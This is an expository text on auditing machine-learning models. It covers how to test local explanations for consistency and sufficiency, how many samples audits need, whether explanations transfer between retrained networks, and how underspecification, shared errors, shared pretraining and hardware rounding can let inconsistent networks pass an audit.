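Retrained networks can agree on every decision and still have different explanations, so an auditor also needs to test the explanations. Many explanations imply a decision for more than one input, and the auditor can check whether each of those inputs receives that decision. If a lender explains a rejection by saying that it turns down everyone with monthly deposits below 2,000 euros, one approved applicant with deposits of 1,500 euros proves the explanation false. The auditor needs only decisions and explanations for this test, not the network's weights or the correct answers.

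### Consistency and sufficiency

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two measures of how well explanations fit decisions. In its example, a classifier names the environment in a landscape photograph, and an explainer justifies the answer "savannah" with "contains a zebra". Let f(x) be the decision on input x and e(x) its explanation.

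- Consistency at x is Pr(f(x′) = f(x) | e(x′) = e(x)). Among photographs with the explanation "contains a zebra", it is the share that the classifier calls savannah.
- Sufficiency at x is Pr(f(x′) = f(x) | e(x) applies to x′). It also counts photographs that contain a zebra but have a different explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree".

Here x′ is a random input from the data the system will process in deployment, so both measures can change if that data changes. Their averages over all x describe the explainer as a whole.

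To estimate either measure, the auditor draws n inputs and records each one's decision and explanation. For input i, let Nᵢ be the number of sampled inputs (including i) that have the same explanation, or to which its explanation applies if the auditor is measuring sufficiency. Let Sᵢ be the number of these that also have the same decision. The estimate is

(1/n) Σᵢ (Sᵢ − 1)/(Nᵢ − 1),

where a term counts as 0 if Nᵢ = 1, because there is then nothing to compare input i with.

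Dasgupta and colleagues measured the sufficiency of the box-shaped rules that Anchors produces on the Adult Income dataset. The model predicted that a 38-year-old man in farming or fishing earned at most 50,000 dollars. With a low precision setting, Anchors returned a rule that applied to 7,438 people in the test set, 95 percent of whom got the same prediction. With a high setting, the rule applied to 1,690 people, 98 percent of whom did. One of the second rule's three conditions was an upper limit on the census's sampling weight, which is not a fact about the man. A rule with high sufficiency therefore nearly always matches the model's predictions, but it may not be useful to anyone.

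### When every input has its own explanation

The estimates fail if explanations never repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues tried an explainer that highlights every word of a film review. Each review had its own explanation, so no two reviews could be compared, and both estimates were 0 although the true values are 1.

Leaving out the empty comparisons would not solve the problem. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two explainers can be indistinguishable on any finite sample, even though one has a consistency and sufficiency of 1 and the other 0.5. An explainer could give each explanation to exactly two inputs with opposite decisions. If the inputs vary continuously, a random sample will practically never contain both members of a pair.

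SHAP has the same difficulty. Exact SHAP values add up to the score minus the average score, so two inputs with identical values must have the same score and the same decision. Consistency is therefore 1, but the estimate on Adult Income was 0.02 because almost no two people had the same values. Keeping only the sign of each value raised the estimate to 0.68, but that figure applies only to the signs, which give an applicant much less information than the values do.

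The number of samples an auditor needs depends on how many different explanations there are. Let p(π) be the share of inputs that receive explanation π, and q(π) the share that count as covered by it. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the estimate is at most

4/n + (Σ p(π)·exp(−(n − 1)·q(π)))², summed over all explanations π.

The first term is chance variation, and the second comes from explanations that appear only once in the sample or not at all. One experiment used a decision tree with 2,048 leaves as the explanation of its own decisions, so both measures were exactly 1. The estimate needed 4,300 samples to reach 0.9, close to the number the formula predicts if all leaves are equally common.

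Dasgupta and colleagues also derive a simpler rule for the sample size, which gives about 14 million samples for 2,048 explanations and a typical error of 0.1. But no term in the sum in their own error bound can exceed 0.37/(n − 1), so fewer than 8,000 samples are always enough for the same target.

### Testing a whole region

Explanations that never repeat can still cover overlapping regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore test a local explanation (Rₓ, gₓ), a region around x plus a simple classifier, on every sampled input that falls in the region. They define the local loss as

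L(x) = Pr(gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ in Rₓ),

the share of inputs in the region for which the simple classifier gives the wrong decision. For Anchors, gₓ always gives the decision f(x), so the local loss is 1 minus the sufficiency.

The auditor chooses a threshold γ and estimates the explainability loss, which is the share of inputs whose local loss is at least γ. With γ = 0.1, for example, it is the share of people whose explanation is wrong for at least 10 percent of the cases it covers. The auditor uses a threshold because an average of the local losses would not distinguish a few very bad explanations from many mediocre ones.

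The auditor in this framework receives randomly drawn inputs, along with the model's decision and explanation for each, but cannot choose the inputs or look inside the model. Loan applicants who pool their letters from the lender would be in this position.

How much applicants can learn by pooling their letters depends on the locality λ, the smallest share of the data that falls in any explanation's region. Suppose inputs have 30 independent features, each spread uniformly over its range, and an explanation covers half the range of every feature. Its region then contains only (1/2)³⁰ of the inputs, or about one in a billion. Even if a million applicants pooled their letters, an applicant who received this explanation would probably not find anyone else in its region. To contain a tenth of the inputs, the region would have to cover about 93 percent of each feature's range.

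### How many inputs are enough

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove an upper bound on the number of inputs by giving a procedure that works:

1. Split the sample into a group whose explanations the auditor will check and a larger group to check them with.
2. For each explanation in the first group, find the inputs from the second group that lie in its region.
3. If there are enough of them, calculate the share on which gₓ and f disagree.
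4. Report the share of checked explanations for which this disagreement exceeds γ.

The procedure needs on the order of 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²) inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε₂ is the permitted error in the reported share and ε₁ is the relative leeway around the threshold γ. The first term covers checking enough explanations, and the second covers finding enough inputs in each region. With γ, ε₁ and ε₂ all equal to 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, the procedure checks about 33,000 explanations and needs about 52,000 inputs in each region. If every region contains a tenth of the data (λ = 0.1), roughly half a million inputs are enough. For the region that covers half of each of 30 features, the procedure needs about 56 trillion.

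A cleverer procedure might need far fewer, so they also prove a lower bound. Let ε be the larger of ε₁ and ε₂. For any auditing procedure, any small λ and any data distribution with at least one continuously varying feature, there are a classifier and an explainer for which the procedure gives an inaccurate answer at least a third of the time if

n ≤ c₀ / (ε·λ^(1 − c₁ε)).

The constants in the proof are c₀ = 1/2592 and c₁ = 8. With ε = 0.01 and the 30-feature region, about 8 million inputs are not enough. This lower bound is much smaller than the 56 trillion, but both bounds grow almost in proportion to 1/λ.

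A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose the data fall into many separate boxes, and each box's explanation is that the classifier approves everyone in it. In the first scenario, half of the explanations are wrong for 10 percent of their box and the other half for 30 percent. In the second, every explanation is wrong for 20 percent of its box. An auditor with only one input per box will find that a fifth of the inputs contradict their explanations in both scenarios. But with γ = 0.15, the explainability loss is 50 percent in the first scenario and 100 percent in the second.

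Two inputs per box would reveal the difference, because errors would occur in pairs more often in the first scenario. The proof therefore uses longer lists of error rates that have the same average, average square, average cube and so on. The auditor then learns nothing about which list is in use until some box contains a certain number of inputs. The last step shows that a sample smaller than the lower bound will probably not put that many inputs in any box.

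The lower bound concerns the worst case and uses an unusual explainer, which reports approval throughout a box even when the person asking for an explanation was rejected. Anchors, by contrast, always matches the decision it explains. The theorem therefore does not show that auditing a given real explainer is equally hard.

Locality can also exaggerate the difficulty, since a single tiny region makes λ tiny even if all the others are large. Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Conditional Averages*, avoid this for explanations that imply one decision throughout a region, as Anchors does. They ask how many samples it takes to predict, for each input, the average decision in its region, with a small squared error on average over all inputs. The answer depends on how many inputs one can pick so that none lies in another's region. They count two such sets:

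- α₁ is the size of the largest set for which every combination of decisions is possible, given what the auditor already knows about the classifier.
- α₂ is the size of the largest set in which each input's region contains some input with the opposite decision.

For an average squared error of ε, an audit needs roughly (α₁ + α₂)/ε samples, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do much better. One extra tiny region raises the counts α₁ and α₂ by at most one each. But if the explanations divide the data into a billion boxes, the counts can reach a billion. Bressan and colleagues see their result as further evidence that auditing takes many samples when there are many small regions.

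### How small real regions are

For gradient explanations, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg analyse data on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, where the classifier puts the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. If an explanation of a point on the outer sphere consists of a ball and a linear classifier, either the linear classifier is wrong for at least a sixth of the inputs in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data. For d = 30, that limit is about one input in 69 trillion.

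The spheres are an artificial case, and for real explainers the paper offers arguments rather than measurements. It argues that a saliency map made with LIME or SmoothGrad, a gradient method, fits its photograph so closely that the implied linear classifier would hardly work on any other natural image, so the locality of such explanations is probably extremely small. On tabular data, Anchors is designed to make its regions as large as possible, and the paper considers it auditable there if there are few features. For photographs, Anchors instead pastes parts of one image over others, which produces regions full of images that nobody would submit.

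Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that people who can only pool decisions and explanations can never audit. This is too strong for tabular data, because the two Anchors rules covered 1,690 and 7,438 people. It is plausible for photographs, though somebody would still have to measure the regions. These results do not cover SHAP explanations, which come with no region, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg leave them to future work.

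### Larger regions

An explanation can restrict only some of the features. A rule that limits three of the 30 features to half their range covers an eighth of the inputs instead of a billionth. Correlation between features also increases coverage. Deposits equal salary in all of the lender's files, so if amounts are spread evenly, a rule that restricts both to the lower half of their range covers half of the applicants, not a quarter. But a simple rule for a large region often has more exceptions. In the Anchors example, the broader rule was right for 95 percent of people and the narrower one for 98 percent.

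Many explanations do not state the region of inputs they apply to, so an auditor cannot test them beyond a single input. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows the set of functions consistent with the decision enough that the set becomes less able to fit random labels. A gradient is not informative if the recipient knows only that the model's score is differentiable. It becomes informative if the provider also guarantees that the score is not too steep or too curved, or that the explanation holds throughout a stated neighbourhood. Such a guarantee gives an auditor a claim to test, but the neighbourhood must also be large enough for sampled inputs to fall in it.

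### Access to the model

An auditor with access to the model can search for counterexamples to an explanation instead of waiting for inputs to fall in a region. In *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020) search for the boundary point closest to an input x by minimising the distance to x among all points where the two classes have equal scores. This took less than a second per input on a 2017 laptop for the networks they tested. If an explanation claims that the decision is the same everywhere within a certain distance of x, a closer boundary point proves it wrong.

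Failing to find such a point is weaker evidence, because the search can stop at a boundary point that is not the closest. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary ran several algorithms that almost always found the same point, which makes large errors less likely but does not rule them out.

Proving that a rule has no exceptions can be very hard even with a complete description of the model. Li (2026), in *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations*, considers classifiers in which new facts can overturn a decision and further facts can restore it. For example, a lender approves an applicant with a stable income and low debt, rejects her after learning of a recent default, and approves her again once she has a guarantor. Li first turns the classifier into a list of the combinations of facts that switch approval on or off. An auditor then wants to know whether a given set of facts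 settles the decision, whatever other facts from the file are disclosed.

Rejections can always be checked quickly, but checking approvals is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Exact checks were feasible on small decision trees for credit, income and medical data, reduced to between 6 and 12 yes-or-no features, and two to four facts were enough to settle a decision. These trees are far smaller than most neural networks.

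### Queries that the auditor chooses

An auditor may be able to submit made-up inputs even without seeing the model's weights. To check a box-shaped region, the auditor can generate random points inside it and request the model's decisions. About 740 queries are enough to estimate the share of exceptions to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, whether the box contains half of the data or a billionth of it. However, this estimate applies only to the generated points, which may be less realistic than the inputs the model will receive in use.

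In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) ask how much explanations reduce the number of queries an audit needs. The auditor tests whether a model is sensitive to a feature, meaning that changing only that feature can change a decision. Without explanations, the auditor can try random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the decision differs for 1 percent of all pairs, trying about 300 random pairs gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

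An auditor can tell from a single counterfactual explanation whether a linear classifier uses a feature. The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the change from the input to its nearest counterfactual is proportional to the classifier's weights. A feature that stays the same has a weight of zero. For the applicant with deposits and salary of 1,800, the nearest counterfactual under network A, which decides on deposits, raises deposits to 2,000 and leaves salary unchanged, so the auditor can conclude that A never uses salary.

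Other explanations help less in the worst case. Anchors can be accurate but so uninformative that an auditor of a linear classifier needs about as many queries as without them. In experiments, however, typical anchors greatly reduced the number of queries. For a decision tree, when the explanation is the path that led to the decision, the number of queries can grow in proportion to the number of nodes.

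The single-query result assumes that the classifier is linear and the provider is truthful. A neural network's boundary is curved, so one counterfactual reveals only the direction of the nearest part of the boundary. A dishonest provider could return a more distant counterfactual that leaves a sensitive feature unchanged. With one more query, an auditor can confirm that this point gets a different decision, but not that it is the closest such point.

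### Testing one network's explanation on another

The same test can measure transfer. Keep the region and the simple classifier from the explanation of network A, but compare them with the decisions of network B:

T(x) = Pr(gₓ(x′) ≠ f_B(x′) | x′ in Rₓ).

The explanation transfers if T(x) is no higher than the local loss L(x) for A. The auditor needs explanations only for A and can test the same set on any number of retrained networks.

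The upper bound on the number of inputs also holds for transfer, because the procedure uses only regions, simple classifiers and decisions, and the regions are still those of A's explanations. The lower bound suits transfer even better than the original problem. If A approves everyone, an explainer that claims approval everywhere is exactly right for A, and the classifier in the proof can serve as B. With γ = 0.1, A and B agree on about 90 percent of inputs, but an auditor with too few inputs per region still cannot reliably estimate what share of A's explanations fail on B.

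Overall agreement limits the loss from transfer only if regions are large. T(x) and L(x) can differ by at most the share of inputs in the region on which A and B disagree. If A and B disagree on a share D of all inputs, and the region contains a share μ of the data, the difference is at most D/μ. For example, the Anchors rule that covers 1,690 people matches the first model's prediction for 1,655 of them. If a second model disagrees with the first on 300 people in the test set, the rule could still match the second model for 98 percent of the people it covers, or for only 80 percent, depending on how many of the 300 it covers. If the rule covers fewer people than the models disagree on, overall agreement does not limit the loss.

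For the lender, the result depends on which applicants are used in the test. Network A's decisions are explained by the rule "reject everyone with deposits below 2,000". Network B applies the same cutoff to salary. Salary equals deposits in every past applicant's file, so B also rejects every past applicant the rule covers, and T(x) is zero. If the auditor instead invents applicants whose deposits and salary vary independently between 0 and 4,000, half of those with deposits below 2,000 have a salary of at least 2,000. B approves them, so T(x) is 50 percent, while the loss for A is still zero.

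Even chosen queries can miss a failure if the region captures only part of what people take from the explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues treat a nearest counterfactual as a claim that the decision stays the same at every shorter distance. For the applicant with deposits and salary of 1,800, this claim transfers perfectly from A to B, because both boundaries are 200 away from her. But B rejects the counterfactual, so the auditor has to submit that point to B as well.

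## When an audit passes networks that are inconsistent

An audit that compares networks' decisions can pass inconsistent networks because of the inputs, the choice of networks, what the auditor records about each decision, or the hardware that runs the networks.

### Too few inputs

Suppose two networks disagree on a share p of all inputs. An auditor who draws n inputs independently at random finds no disagreement with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5 percent gives the highest rate of disagreement that a clean result cannot rule out with 95 percent confidence:

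(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For n = 1,000, the exact value is 0.299 percent and the rule gives 0.3 percent. If the lender decides on 100,000 applications a year, the two networks could disagree on about 300 of them, even though they agreed on all 1,000 the auditor checked. A single disagreement among the 1,000 would raise the limit to about 0.47 percent.

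The rule assumes independent inputs. If the 1,000 files come from 250 people who each applied four times with nearly the same figures, the limit is closer to 3/250, or 1.2 percent. An auditor can lower the limit to 0.01 percent with 30,000 independent inputs, and needs only the networks' decisions on them, not the correct answers.

Testing on more inputs gives no information about networks that have not been trained yet. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recognition model with six random seeds and measured its word error rate, roughly the share of words it gets wrong. To compare accents, they divided the rate for the worst-served group by the rate for the best-served one. When they enlarged the test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings and balanced the groups, the uncertainty due to the choice of recordings shrank ninefold,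 but the standard deviation between seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22.

The formula also applies to networks. If ten retrained networks all pass a test, up to 26 percent of further retrainings could still fail it. Lowering that limit to 5 percent requires 59 retrained networks that all pass.

### Inputs that would separate the networks

The 3/n limit applies only to inputs from the same source as the sample. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. The lender's procedure is underspecified because it could return A, which uses deposits, or B, which uses salary.

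D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a structural failure, in which relying on a misleading feature improves performance on the training data. Every well-trained network then has the same defect, whereas the defects of an underspecified procedure vary with the seed. An auditor can run stress tests to reveal these varying defects. The tests compare results between subgroups, use inputs from a different source, or change one thing about an input and check whether the output changes.

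In one experiment, 50 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different seeds averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on the standard test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the standard images did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

Pairs of these networks disagreed on 16 percent of the ImageNet test images but on 51 percent of ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. Part of this increase follows from the networks' low accuracy on ObjectNet, which was 26 percent. If their errors were independent and never fell on the same wrong class, they would disagree on 93 percent of it. The ObjectNet classes also seem to be harder than average, since the networks disagreed on 24.5 percent of the ImageNet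 photographs of those classes. Even so, an audit that used only those ImageNet photographs would find about half as much disagreement as one that used ObjectNet.

The difference can be much more specific than a general loss of accuracy. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the last layer. On the standard test, all 100 networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and pairs of networks chose the same label for 93.1 percent of the examples. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on only about 71 to 73 percent, so the networks would have looked very consistent in an audit that used this test.

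McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on sentence pairs constructed to expose shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that only checks whether the same words occur in both will answer that it does. On pairs like this one, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent. The explanation that a network relies on word overlap fits the network that got every pair wrong, but it doesn't transfer to the one that rejected about two thirds of these inferences.

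The constructed set had six main categories, and the networks' results were fairly consistent in five of them. A stress test can therefore miss the difference between networks unless its designer thinks to include the kind of sentence that reveals it.

In a more recent example, Ginjala and colleagues trained speech recognition models from six seeds on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. The models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out audiobooks. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, the error rates differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest. Training on 960 hours of more varied audiobook recordings reduced but did not remove the seed's influence on differences between groups of speakers.

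An auditor with access to the weights may be able to find such differences without guessing which inputs reveal them. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes earlier work by Juneja and colleagues on McCoy's 100 networks. The networks that relied on word overlap and those that used sentence structure lay in separate basins, which are low-loss regions of weight space with higher loss between them. An auditor could look for this kind of split first and then search for inputs that explain it. The evidence so far comes from one set of networks, and networks separated in this way do not necessarily make different decisions.

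Choosing a network because it did well on one test set does not solve the problem either. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* compares the certified robustness of the same networks on two test sets. The results correlated strongly for MNIST digits, but the correlation was as low as 0.31 for networks trained on the Mars Frost dataset.

### Shared errors and shared shortcuts

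Of the 9,815 standard test examples that McCoy and colleagues used, all 100 networks labelled 6,526 correctly and 526 incorrectly. An audit that passed every unanimous decision would pass 7,052 decisions, and about one in 13 of them would be wrong. Some of these apparent errors may come from mistakes in the dataset's labels. Others involve sentences that share many words, which suggests that all the networks relied on word overlap to some degree.

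If every network relies on the same shortcut for an example, such as word overlap, an explanation that mentions the shortcut is true of all of them and so transfers. The problem arises when the shortcut is unavailable. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around lesions they consider cancerous. Retrained copies could all learn to use the ink and agree on every marked photograph. On photographs without ink, they would have to use other features, and may not all use the same ones.

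Comparing unrelated models instead of retrained copies only partly solves the problem, because unrelated models can also make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Some of this agreement may come from especially tempting wrong options or from questions with an incorrect answer key. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

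*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) is weak evidence that models make the same mistakes, although its figures seem to show even stronger dependence than the previous comparison. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). Because the outcome is the same for all three models, their errors would be highly correlated even if their forecasts were unrelated. If two people chose probabilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and half of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75.

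To find shared errors, an auditor needs correct answers for a random sample of the unanimous decisions. If all 300 decisions in a sample are right, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1 percent on the error rate among unanimous decisions. Another language model is a cheaper but less reliable source of answers. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it makes the same mistake.

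Checking a network's decisions against the correct answers can still miss a shortcut that works on every sampled input. If the auditor suspects that the network relies on a particular feature, such as the ink, they can remove it from some photographs and see whether the decisions change.

### Networks that share a pretrained model

All 100 of McCoy's networks started from the same pretrained BERT, so we can't tell from them how a different pretraining run would have affected the results. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by pretraining BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuning each version 20 times. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. For each of the 100 networks, they measured the correlation between how strongly its ratings associated a profession with women rather than men and the actual share of women in that profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7,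 although the networks were about equally accurate. Networks from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations.

From the statistics they report, one can estimate the share ρ of the variance that lies between pretraining runs. It is about 0.30 for this task and 0.26 for one in which the networks decide whom a pronoun refers to. These estimates are rough because there were only five pretraining runs. To estimate the average over all possible pretraining runs, M fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model are worth as much as

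1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

networks that each had their own pretraining run. With ρ = 0.3, 20 copies are worth three such networks, and no number of copies is worth more than 3.3.

An audit of fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model represents the lender's next network well if the lender keeps fine-tuning that model, but not once the supplier replaces it. The guarantee for independently drawn networks in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* has the same limit, because separate fine-tuning runs of one pretrained model are independent draws only from the networks that can be produced by fine-tuning that model.

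Auditors may not know that two models are related. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, yet the researchers knew of no public statement that the models were connected. An auditor who used these two as independent checks would in effect be querying the same model twice.

### Labels and averages

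High overall agreement can hide frequent disagreement within a small group. Suppose a group makes up 2 percent of applicants, and two networks disagree on 30 percent of its members and on nobody else. Overall agreement is then 99.4 percent. A random sample of 1,000 files would contain about 20 people from this group. Even if the networks agreed on all 20, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on their disagreement within the group would be about 14 percent.

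D'Amour and colleagues retrained a network for diagnosing skin conditions ten times and found that accuracy on some skin types varied more between networks than overall accuracy did. Small groups give noisier results, so they shuffled the skin types at random to see how much variation chance would produce. Accuracy varied more than chance would readily explain on only one of the four types they discuss (p = 0.03), which is weak evidence given four comparisons.

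The evidence from speech recognition is stronger. In Ginjala and colleagues' experiment, word error rates for Black speakers, the group with the highest error in one dataset, spanned 4.68 points across six seeds. The 95 percent interval a researcher would report for a single run was only 1.76 points wide. This comparison probably understates the seed's influence, because six draws from a bell curve typically span about 2.5 standard deviations, while a 95 percent interval spans 3.9.

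Ginjala and colleagues also estimated how many seeds per model are needed to detect a difference of 0.5 in the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's. They estimated five for ethnicity and 94 for accent. Because these estimates rest on six runs, they consider them accurate only to an order of magnitude and take 94 to mean more seeds than anyone will train.

Comparing only final labels also hides differences in the networks' probabilities. D'Amour and colleagues describe two networks that detect eye disease in retinal photographs and differ only in their seed. Their calibration was nearly identical for the four camera types in the training data but differed markedly for a fifth type that was not in the training data. An auditor can detect such differences by recording the probabilities, which the networks calculate anyway.

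### The same weights on different hardware

Even a single network can make different decisions on different computers. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, and graphics processors (GPUs) often round more coarsely to save time. A decision changes if the rounding error moves the score across the threshold. TF32, a fast setting on Nvidia GPUs, rounds the numbers it multiplies to ten binary digits after the leading one, so it rounds amounts between 1,024 and 2,048 to whole numbers. An applicant with deposits of 1,999.60 euros would count as having 2,000, and network A would approve her under TF32 but reject her under more precise arithmetic.

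Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, measured how often this happens. They kept the models, records and thresholds fixed and used data on income, employment, mortgage applications and hospital readmissions. The table shows how many of the 204,204 decisions of a language model with 4 billion weights differed from a 64-bit calculation on one type of GPU:

| Number format | Decisions changed | GPU-hours per million decisions |
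|---|---|---|
| Strict 32-bit | 0 | 12.2 |
| TF32 | 41 | 2.8 |
| BF16 (16-bit) | 586 | 1.6 |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 3,654 | 3.6 |

The FP8 run also used different serving software, so its decisions and running time don't show the effect of the number format alone. On a second type of GPU, TF32 changed 39 decisions. Only about 22 of those had also changed on the first type, so the hardware influenced whose decision changed.

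These changes rarely affected the result of a fairness audit. TF32 changed no pass or fail verdicts in Zhang and Chu's planned tests. The clearest change under FP8 was in a language model with 24 billion weights that predicted whether people were employed. The gap between the shares of men and women it classified as employed fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, below the study's limit of 5 points.

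FP8 changed the model's verdict from fail to pass, but it also raised the overall share of people classified as employed from 45 to 54 percent. When Zhang and Chu made both configurations select the same number of people, the gap under FP8 was 5.4 points and the model failed again. The original gap had a 95 percent interval from 4.3 to 7.0 points, so the verdict was already in doubt before the number format changed it. In the study's small neural networks, a new random seed changed 6 of 60 verdicts, while changes to the arithmetic alone changed none.

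Individual decisions can change even when totals stay the same. On the hospital data, each configuration flagged the 10 percent of stays with the highest predicted risk of readmission, about 2,000 stays. FP8 replaced 232 of them with others. An audit that compared only the number of flags would find no difference. This model was barely better than chance at predicting readmission, so a more accurate one might produce more consistent flags.

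Rounding also matters for counterfactuals that barely cross the decision boundary, since a small error can move them back across it. An auditor can avoid these problems by testing the network in the configuration that will make the decisions, and repeating the test whenever the hardware, software or number format changes. If a company runs the model on its own servers, outsiders currently cannot verify which configuration it uses. A developer may also choose a model because it passes, so the auditor should set the terms of the test in advance.

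### Remedies and their costs

| Condition | Audit result | What can remain hidden | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few inputs | No disagreement in n inputs | Disagreement on up to about 3/n of all inputs | A larger independent sample | Ten times the inputs for a tenth of the limit, but no correct answers |
| Separating inputs missing | High agreement on ordinary inputs | Different decisions on other kinds of input | Stress tests, including inputs that vary correlated features separately | Expert time to design them, with no assurance of finding every difference |
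| Shared error or shortcut | Unanimous decisions | Wrong decisions, or reliance on a feature that may disappear | Correct answers for a sample of unanimous decisions, and tests with the suspected shortcut removed | About 300 expert judgements, all confirming the decisions, for an error limit of 1 percent |
| Shared pretrained model | Agreement among fine-tuned copies | Differences that a new pretrained model would bring | Several pretraining runs, or a claim limited to one pretrained model | Pretraining is often unaffordable, while limiting the claim costs nothing |
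| Only labels or averages compared | High overall agreement | Differences in scores or in small groups | Recorded scores, and a separate sample from each group | Almost nothing for scores, and about 300 inputs per group for a limit of 1 percent |
| Different hardware or number format | Agreement in the tested configuration | Changed decisions near the threshold | Tests in the configuration in use, repeated after every change | Another run per configuration, at 1.6 to 12.2 GPU-hours per million decisions for the smaller language model |
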